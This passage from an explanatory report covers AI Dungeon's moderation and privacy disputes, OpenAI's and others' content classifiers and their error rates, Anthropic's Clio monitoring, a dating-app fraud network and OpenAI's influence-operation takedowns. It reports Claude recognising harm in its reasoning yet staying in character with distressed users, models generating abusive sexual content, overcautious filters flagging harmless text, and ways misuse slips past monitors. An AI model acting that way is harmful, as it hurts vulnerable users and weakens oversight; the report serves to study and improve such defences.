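These mistakes had serious consequences because the first version of the system banned players automatically. Latitude has admitted that it banned some by mistake and others for content they had not written. Players also found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model had the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

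A player could be blamed for the model's writing because the game continues a story by sending earlier parts of it back to the model, including sentences the model wrote. A filter that checks this text can't distinguish the player's sentences from the model's unless the game keeps track of who wrote them. An anonymous reader commented under Techdirt's article that players who submitted text the AI had generated were banned automatically. This is weak evidence, but it fits what Latitude admitted. OpenAI's first explanation, that players were typing words that caused the problem, was therefore incomplete.

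### The dispute over reading private stories

Latitude's staff also read stories that the filter had flagged. According to Vice, the company told players that staff would stop reading if a flag appeared to be wrong, but might look through the player's other stories if it appeared to be right. Walton said this happened in "very few cases". But staff could only discover a false alarm by reading some of the story, so the filter's mistakes led them to read the private writing of players who had done nothing wrong.

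The players who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate content, but they objected to strangers reading stories they had never meant to share. A Reddit user called CabbieCat, who had survived child sexual abuse, found the game therapeutic because a player could pause or edit a scene at will. CabbieCat compared Latitude's announcement to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom". On Discord, a player called Wolfe worried that Latitude could keep extending its rules beyond a ban on underage content, which almost everyone might accept.

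The privacy objection is strong, particularly since Latitude had let players believe their unpublished stories were private. But it conflicts with the other main complaint, about wrongful bans, because a person should check a flag before it leads to a ban, and that requires reading the story. Latitude could satisfy both groups only by no longer punishing players for what the filter found in private stories, which it eventually did. Latitude says that OpenAI had required it to moderate stories manually, and that it ended the practice in August 2021.

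By then, some private text had already leaked through the effort to detect abuse. On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor for Taskup, a company used by OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. The contractor labelled text so that OpenAI could learn to identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, who may have typed real names and places into an adventure. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the supplier.

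Latitude was slow to tell players about either leak. It blames the delay in telling them about the contractor on its lawyers and on OpenAI, which had to approve its public statements. Gizmodo reports that Latitude took nearly six months to acknowledge the April leak, in which the engineer obtained usernames and unpublished stories. According to AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude knows of nobody else who used the flaw.

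### Whether the misuse stopped or moved

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a compromise with OpenAI in a statement that Techdirt quotes. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players could continue, though more slowly. This was a sensible way to handle adult stories that OpenAI's filter barred and Latitude allowed. It also meant that requests OpenAI's filter had flagged still got answers, though not from OpenAI's models. Latitude's rules still prohibited sexual content involving children, but Latitude now had to enforce them alone for the redirected requests.

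Latitude then gradually moved away from OpenAI. A roadmap from AI Dungeon lists a new version of Griffin, another of the game's models, built on GPT-J, whose weights are public. AI Dungeon was still sending requests to OpenAI's Davinci model on December 13, 2021, according to its *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*. By early 2024, most of the models listed in AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates* were openly published, although Latitude had added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for its top subscribers.

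Some players left for other services. Within days of Latitude's first statement, a Utah Business reporter watched the Discord server of NovelAI, a new competitor, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members. NovelAI was building on GPT-Neo, an open model whose use OpenAI could not monitor. Most of these people may have wanted only privacy or a filter that worked, but there is no way to tell how many wanted the banned stories.

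Similar misuse continued elsewhere. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the security company UpGuard collected about 1,000 prompts in 24 hours from AI systems that were leaking them. Some came from sexual role-play, and some of those scenarios involved children. UpGuard could not identify the services, so nothing connects them to AI Dungeon's former players. The finding shows that cutting off one game or provider could not end this kind of use once capable models were available to download.

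Latitude now tries to control the model rather than the player. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies to each entry and discards those that fail its filter, which targets the sexual exploitation of children. Players aren't flagged or banned for private single-player stories, and staff don't review those stories when the filter blocks something. Players who think the filter has made a mistake can press a button to continue, which sends the story anonymously for review, according to AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*. This approach avoids the wrongful bans of 2021, but it also lets someone repeatedly try to get such material in private without losing their account.

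### Steven Adler's account

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, wrote about the case in *The New York Times* in October 2025. DT Next published a shorter version as *Moral hazard*. Adler recalls stories that quickly turned into sexual fantasies, including encounters with children and violent abductions. He writes that sometimes the user started these fantasies and sometimes the AI did.

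Adler cites an analysis that found more than 30% of players' conversations "explicitly lewd". This is probably the AetherDevSecOps analysis, since the figure and wording match. OpenAI may have had internal figures that Adler could not publish, but the number he used four years later seems to have come from an outsider's word search of leaked stories. In an interview summarised in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*, he spoke only of "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic".

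OpenAI's March 2022 account, which Adler co-wrote, helps explain the lack of numbers. OpenAI found it hard to classify individual answers reliably, and even harder to measure their effects across all its customers. Its internal studies of these effects "often raised more questions than answers".

Adler also says that OpenAI banned erotic uses altogether, after months of debate, because his team lacked the tools to manage them safely and worried most about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI's notice of November 2021 had given only one reason, that its detection systems were unreliable. Adler's emphasis on mental health may partly reflect the debate in 2025, since he was responding to Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults because OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health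 problems among its users.

Adler asked OpenAI to prove this by regularly publishing figures, perhaps every quarter, that would show whether the problems were getting better. In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the planned feature, according to The Decoder. They argued that minors would find ways around the protections, and the company was still struggling with errors in its age detection. By March, OpenAI had postponed the feature indefinitely.

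## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Latitude's rushed filter for AI Dungeon flagged harmless stories and let forbidden ones through. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 also raised many false alarms, partly by design, and in 2022 the company introduced a better one trained on its customers' traffic. Classifiers have since improved on most kinds of content. But when misuse is very rare, even a good classifier flags far more legitimate requests than abusive ones, and some misuse can't be detected from any single message.

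### GPT-3's three-level filter

The GPT-3 filter was a language model. A developer sent it text and got back a single token: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. OpenAI required developers to use it to stop unsafe answers, according to the forum thread *Applying the content filter*. The founder who started the thread had read that the filter's output should be one token long, thought this limited the whole application to one-word answers, and asked whether to apply for an exception.

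Each label came with a log probability, a measure of the model's confidence. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf explained that developers could still show a text labelled 2 if this number was below -0.355, a probability of about 70%. The person asking had tried GPT-3 in Romanian, seen harmless text flagged as unsafe, and wondered about words such as "cum", Romanian for "how". In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, another developer reported generating a list of animals, including a bee, a duck and a whale, which the filter labelled 2 with a log probability of -0.3544, just above the cutoff.

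OpenAI told developers little about how common such mistakes were. When a developer asked in *How does the content filter work?* how often the filter agreed with users' feedback, the answer was only that the filter erred on the side of caution.

### A moderation model trained on live traffic

In August 2022, OpenAI released a new classifier, the Moderation endpoint. Developers could use it for free on text generated with OpenAI's API, but not on text from elsewhere (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a technical paper by the same team, which included Steven Adler, explains how they built the classifier.

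The new model gave each text eight separate scores instead of placing it on one scale. Five were for the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three were for severe forms of these: sexual content involving minors, hateful content with threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The instructions for the people labelling the training data also described acceptable content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it.

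The hard part was finding enough examples of harmful text, since only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which scores from the current classifier help determine what people label next. They drew a large random sample of live traffic, masked personal information and ran the classifier on it. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where its classification was least certain. People labelled these texts, and the team trained a new version on them and repeated the process.

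To test active learning, the team started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For individual categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many examples as random selection did.

The rarity of undesired texts also made the labelling harder to check, because an annotator who marked every text as harmless would agree with an auditor almost every time. For each category, the auditors therefore looked at ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%.

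The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier is at every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. On live traffic, a version trained only on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised it to 0.62. This is a strong argument for letting providers train classifiers on their customers' text, although the 4chan leak of AI Dungeon stories showed that labelling such text carries risks.

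On OpenAI's public test set, the new model scored 0.80 on hate and 0.74 on violence, while Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored 0.69 and 0.52. Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's own data. Each classifier had an advantage on tests that followed its maker's definitions of harm, so the scores partly measure agreement with those definitions.

An early version of the classifier labeled "black women" as hateful. To teach the model that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough by itself to make a text hateful, the team added artificial sentences that made the same insulting claims about groups of people and about objects such as a black blanket. This helped, but the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than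 English, and the team had not rigorously tested the model on them, so the Romanian speaker may not have been much better off.

Some developers found the new model too lenient. In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, one reported that the model passed a crude insult that the old filter had correctly labelled unsafe. OpenAI had left the harassment category out of the public version because it still needed work, which is probably why the insult passed.

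The current model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, also accepts images and has thirteen labels, including two for advice on illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it scored 0.83 for harassment and 0.82 for graphic violence on the company's public test data, up from 0.62 and 0.61 in 2022. The score for hate stayed at about 0.8. No label specifically covers fraud or deception.

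Customers still have to decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, advises them to treat scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block. If an application displays an answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only when the answer is complete, after the user has read most of it. The label for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image sent by itself always scores 0 for that label.

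### What independent tests found

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. One dataset focused on implied prejudice, which may contain no slurs. OpenAI's service missed 53.4% of the hateful texts in that dataset and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Amazon's missed 25.1% and flagged 12.9%.

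Google's service shows why recall is a poor measure by itself. On a set of longer and more explicit comments, it missed 1.8% of the hateful ones, the best result of the five services, but it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. In another test, Hartmann and colleagues gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400. All five services often relied on the mention of a group when flagging texts, the same weakness that OpenAI's team had tried to remove. The audit came before OpenAI's current model. It also used online comments and similar texts, so it is weaker evidence of how well these services handle prompts.

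More recent tests have found both false alarms and missed harmful material. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored a respectable 80.3 for safety, but largely by flagging harmless material, and it scored only 11.7 on the measure of over-sensitivity. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but could miss many harmful items. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though these filters may not have been built to detect some of the test material.

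The best results come from *BELLS-O*, a test of 33 systems by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no guardrail product to sell. The leading systems detected 93% to 96% of harmful prompts and answers. Qwen3Guard, the best on prompts, caught 94.9% and raised no false alarms.

These prompts were easier than real traffic because the researchers excluded borderline cases. They also used only 300 harmless prompts. A system that flags none of 300 could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, or 100,000 false flags in ten million requests. One general-purpose model at first scored a suspiciously high 97%, apparently because a related model had written some of the test prompts. Its score fell to 94% after the researchers had those prompts reworded.

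When users disguised their requests, the dedicated detectors did much worse. Many seemed to react to the disguise rather than the request. The typical detector flagged about half of the harmless requests written in the same style, while general-purpose models flagged 14%. Newer and larger general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks.

Waibl and colleagues tested products on the market and left out the classifiers that providers such as Anthropic build for their own models, since other companies can't install them. Those classifiers may be much better than the products tested.

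### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider handles ten million requests, of which 100 are misuse. A classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision is then 95 out of roughly 10,095, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read more than 100 flagged requests for each real case of misuse.

The same classifier would look excellent if the content it screens for were more common. The first three rows of this table use the rates that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic.

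| What the classifier looks for | Share of requests | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 323,000 | 9,660 | 97% |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | 3,800 | about 10,000 | 28% |
| Hateful threats | 0.017% | 1,615 | about 10,000 | 14% |
| Misuse in the example | 0.001% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

A second check helps a lot. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and throws out 99% of the false ones, about 85 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 46%. Recall falls from 95% to 85.5% because the second check also discards some of the misuse that the first one caught.

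A slow, expensive second check is practical because it runs on so few requests. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, screening answers with GPT-5.2 cost $0.95 per thousand. At that price, ten million checks would cost $9,500, but checking only the 10,095 flagged requests would cost less than $10. If a person needed two minutes to read each flagged request, the second check would also cut reading time from about 336 hours to about six.

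This calculation assumes that a mistake by the first check doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. But both could easily wrongly flag a scene from a crime novel or a question from a security engineer. If the second check removed only 90% of the false flags, 1,000 would remain and precision would be about 8% rather than 46%.

Providers rarely publish figures to compare with these, but OpenAI did for its image generator, DALL·E 2, in May 2022, when only selected users had access. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that the company's systems flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. This precision of 30% is far above the 0.9% in the example. Confirmed violations were probably also more common, at up to 15 in 100,000 images compared with one in 100,000 requests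 in the example. False alarms made up less than 0.035% of images, about a third of the example's rate. The update doesn't estimate how many violations the systems missed, so the recall can't be calculated.

A provider can also screen more strictly where misuse is more likely. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. If one in 100 of these users' requests is misuse, the classifier could raise ten times as many false alarms as in the example and about half of its flags would still be correct.

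### Looking across conversations and accounts

Counting flags per account gives a provider more evidence than a single flag, but a customer who sends many harmless requests may also collect a few. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independent errors. A harmful project may produce no flags if each of its requests looks harmless.

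Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find such patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model first summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user set. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries. A model titles and describes each group, then combines the groups into broader ones. An analyst can start with a few dozen large topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

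In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety work, Anthropic keeps these groups, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts.

Clio found one large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of that kind, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinated.

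Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A version of Claude rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers with questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of those conversations may have contained no harmful output because Claude refused. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

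Clio relies on patterns, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, which might be the most dangerous kind. It also excludes some trusted organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a Clio group alone, because the group may include innocent people.

Anthropic has also used hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can read a short account of what someone has been doing over many sessions. This suits long tasks that Claude carries out on a computer, where each click is meaningless by itself. But a detail left out of the first summary is missing from all the later ones, so the model has to pick out what might matter in each interaction before it has processed the rest.

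### The dating-app network

The network of fake dating profiles mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, was large enough to leave many patterns. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them, or roughly 94 for each person.

About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to take video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these people to tap. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages. The studio's software also faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

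A classifier screening one of these conversations would have had little to flag, because the fraud lay in how the studio advertised the service. The studio's instructions told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to avoid requests for photos or video calls. Those instructions look suspicious in hindsight, but an honest companion app might also tell its characters to stay in role. A better classifier for single messages would not have solved this problem. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about biological research, where the same request can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

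In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character. In some of these, users had revealed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that checked the reasoning as well as the answers might have caught these cases, but finding a handful of them among millions of messages would again raise the problem of false alarms.

Anthropic does not say what first exposed the network. The vast majority of the network's accounts were connected to Chinese proxy services, which hide where requests come from. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its broader measures against account abuse.

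## Covert influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports, 2024 to 2026

A covert influence operation tries to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Like the dating-app messages, each post may look ordinary, and the deception lies in who publishes it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for seven comments on a news story could be a student, an advertiser or a Russian propagandist. OpenAI has a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers to tell them apart, and since 2024 it has published many of the team's cases.

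### The reports

The series began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five state-linked groups, mainly hackers, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, described five operations the company had stopped over the previous three months. None had gained a significantly larger audience by using its models.

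Later reports covered influence operations alongside other misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, describes ten cases: six involve influence operations, two involve hacking, one involves deceptive job applications by IT workers, and one is a scam. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, added seven case studies, four of them on covert influence.

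Since then, OpenAI has published shorter reports on single themes. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. A report in August covered a Russian operation, and another on October 8 covered Russian and Iranian operations. By then OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

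### How an investigation runs

The case studies show roughly how the investigators work. They start with a lead, which may come from OpenAI's own monitoring or from another company. They read the requests made by the account behind it and look for other accounts that behave similarly. Language and working hours are useful clues. In one February 2026 case, users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and were mostly active during mainland office hours.

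The investigators then search the internet for text the model has written. An exact match can reveal which social media account posted the text, and Facebook may show where a page's administrators are. A page called El Horizonte claimed to have its editorial office in Argentina, but its administrators were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Some users delete the dashes from ChatGPT's text, or ask for text without any, to make it look less like AI writing. Investigators still matched some articles of this kind to the text ChatGPT had produced, but heavier editing would make that harder.

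OpenAI bans the accounts behind these operations, shares what it has learned with other companies or the authorities, and publishes some of its cases. Each case study describes the actor, its behaviour, the text or images the model produced, and the impact. Most leave out when the accounts were opened and banned, so readers have to work out the time between the first misuse and the ban from other dates, such as those of published articles. The February 2026 report explains how the investigation began for only one of its four influence cases, which started with a lead from Meta.

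OpenAI grades the impact of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 and Brookings published. Nimmo is now the principal investigator on OpenAI's team. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation spreads to several platforms or several communities, and a Category 3 operation spreads to several of both. In Category 4 the operation reaches mainstream media, and in Category 5 a celebrity or politician takes it up. A Category 6 operation leads to violence, a change in policy or some other concrete response.

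The scale measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that started it, not how many people see it or whether it changes their minds. Trolling Stone, an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each. OpenAI put it at the low end of Category 4 because some regional news sites had published its articles. Fish Food wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI put Fish Food lower, at the high end of Category 3. One of its tweets had more than 150,000 views, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content.

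### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included posting hostile comments and sending Japanese politicians complaints supposedly from foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

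OpenAI connects the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit regular reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and there were similar teams elsewhere. The teams reportedly used thousands of accounts and had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the teams ran these models themselves, no AI company had logs of the output.

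The investigators could check some of the other claims. The user described a campaign to spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and fake obituaries had circulated in August 2023. So the operations had probably been running for at least two years before OpenAI banned the account. The account stayed open for at least two weeks after the refusal, but OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly how long, or what first drew its attention to the user.

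The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. By late November, the most-watched version of its video on YouTube had four views, and the best-performing image found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. In another report, the user said that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

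Views are a poor measure of the harassment, though, because a campaign to silence one person can succeed without an audience. The operators claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against the dissident Hui Bo and created dozens of accounts imitating his. When investigators looked, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name returned the fake accounts first. The user also wrote that some dissidents had stopped posting. OpenAI did not rate the operations on the Breakout Scale.

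Refusing to help with the plan did little to delay it, and the ban closed one account in an effort that employed hundreds of people. OpenAI gained mostly information. Nimmo told reporters that the account had "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

### Articles by people who do not exist

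The lead from Meta concerned an account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user had ChatGPT write social media posts and long articles about African politics. These generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to annoy Donald Trump's team. OpenAI called the operation No Bell.

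African news sites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. In total, 53 articles appeared online under his name. Investigators found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's research database. His photo also appeared on a networking site for Russian lawyers, where it belonged to a law student in St Petersburg. The operation did much worse on Facebook, where its largest known page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it. OpenAI rated the operation a low Category 4. The company did not say how long the account had been active, and it is unknown whether the user came back under another name.

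The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. On another occasion, the user had ChatGPT modify an image that Gemini had apparently made, and the result became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Google would probably have seen the image requests but not the articles that explained their purpose, and OpenAI could see Gemini's images only if the user brought them back to ChatGPT.

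An Iranian operation used the same method more successfully. It used ChatGPT to polish articles on the war between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors, under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The earliest article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI exposed the operation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

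OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which drew few responses, Category 2. OpenAI thought a for-hire company was probably responsible but could not identify it. The ban did not remove what was already published. Middle East Monitor, a British site that had run at least 21 of the articles, took down the authors' pages, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One invented author's posts on Daily Kos, an American site whose community section is open to anyone, were still up when NPR checked.

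### Operations that returned after a ban

OpenAI first reported on Stop News, a Russian operation, in October 2024, and the operation was back a year later. OpenAI (2025) describes how Stop News promoted a brand called Newstop Africa, partly through articles that listed Newstop alongside real news organisations to make it seem more credible. An OpenAI model made at least one of the images that the operation's main X account for Africa posted. The same users generated advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling.

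That mixture helped link the new accounts to the old ones because it suggested a marketing company that sold propaganda as one of its services, as OpenAI had seen the year before. Such a company has a financial reason to return, and a ban does little more than make it open new accounts. The operation had also shifted towards short videos by 2025, but they don't appear to have attracted a large audience.

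The Iranian operation Storm-2035 also returned. Microsoft described it publicly in August 2024, and a week later OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to find and ban the operation's ChatGPT accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI listed it under "recidivist influence activity".

Another group went to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that Anthropic later exposed the actor behind A2Z, a network that OpenAI had stopped the year before. OpenAI's own logs would have shown only that the group's activity ended. A provider that counts only the banned groups that return to its own service will therefore overestimate how well its bans work.

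### Dark Clark, the first Category 5

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly for office work. Its members had the model write reports to an unknown superior about their work in Latin America, where they were trying to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI called the operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly ran a think tank called the Social Research Center.

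The think tank had real employees, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Investigators concluded that the group controlled the think tank because the group's members discussed wages, hiring and firing with ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The group also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. One recording circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz, which the government had to deny.

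The Category 5 rating came from a hoax in Peru. The operators reported that in May they had posed as the education authority in Lima and told schools by email to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

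The school event and the politician's reaction were public, but the evidence for the email comes from what the operators told their superior. OpenAI warned that such claims "cannot be taken at face value", since the group also took credit for events it had nothing to do with. If the group invented its part in this one, the rating, OpenAI's highest so far, is too high. The other hoaxes would still have prompted several fact-checks and official denials. The operation had been active since at least the spring, and it is too early to know whether it will return.

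### What outsiders found first

People outside OpenAI had often exposed part of an operation before the company reported on it. In August 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The network's website turned up in OpenAI's "cyber special operations" case. The newsletter Africa Confidential had already reported that Manuel Godsin did not exist. In September 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of an American think tank, connected the news site REST Media to Rybar. Five months later, OpenAI reported that the main Fish Food user had used ChatGPT to promote the site.

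These researchers worked from public evidence, such as a false biography or a website's connections, and generally could not tell whether an operation used AI, or which model. OpenAI started with the requests sent to its models. It could see instructions from managers and plans that nobody had carried out, including a proposal to interfere in an African election, but it had to look on the open internet to find out what happened next.

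Dark Clark shows how the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Lupa Media, a fact-checking outlet, had reported in March 2026 on a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine, and the Bolivian government had denied the story about the water. The stories looked unrelated until OpenAI read the reports that claimed both as the work of one group. The fact-checkers refuted the individual stories months earlier, but OpenAI was better placed to identify who was behind them.

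OpenAI was apparently the first to expose the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, though the institute's website had been registered in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's report. According to that report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation started with AI-generated social media posts, which led to the website. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among the institute's experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty", to Russia's advantage. Researchers listed on the site have said they had no connection with the institute, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. OpenAI rated the operation a low Category 3. Most of its posts had few views, though its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

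### Whether AI only speeds up old methods

OpenAI has drawn much the same conclusion throughout the series. In May 2024, Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way, as LAist reported. The October 2025 report described attackers adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new capabilities from OpenAI's models. A year later, OpenAI wrote that Dark Clark and the Iranian operation closely resembled complex operations "of the pre-AI age".

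In Fish Food, one user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. The wording differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the accounts probably explain much more of the gap than the text does.

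Much of what worked in the other cases also depended on people or older tricks. Dark Clark's think tank mostly published research by its own staff, and a Russian group had set up a fake news outlet in a similar way in 2020. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked on the Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social media analysis company Graphika, offers some support from outside OpenAI. It found that operations using AI varied in quality, and that some relied on masses of poor, provocative material that hardly anyone engaged with.

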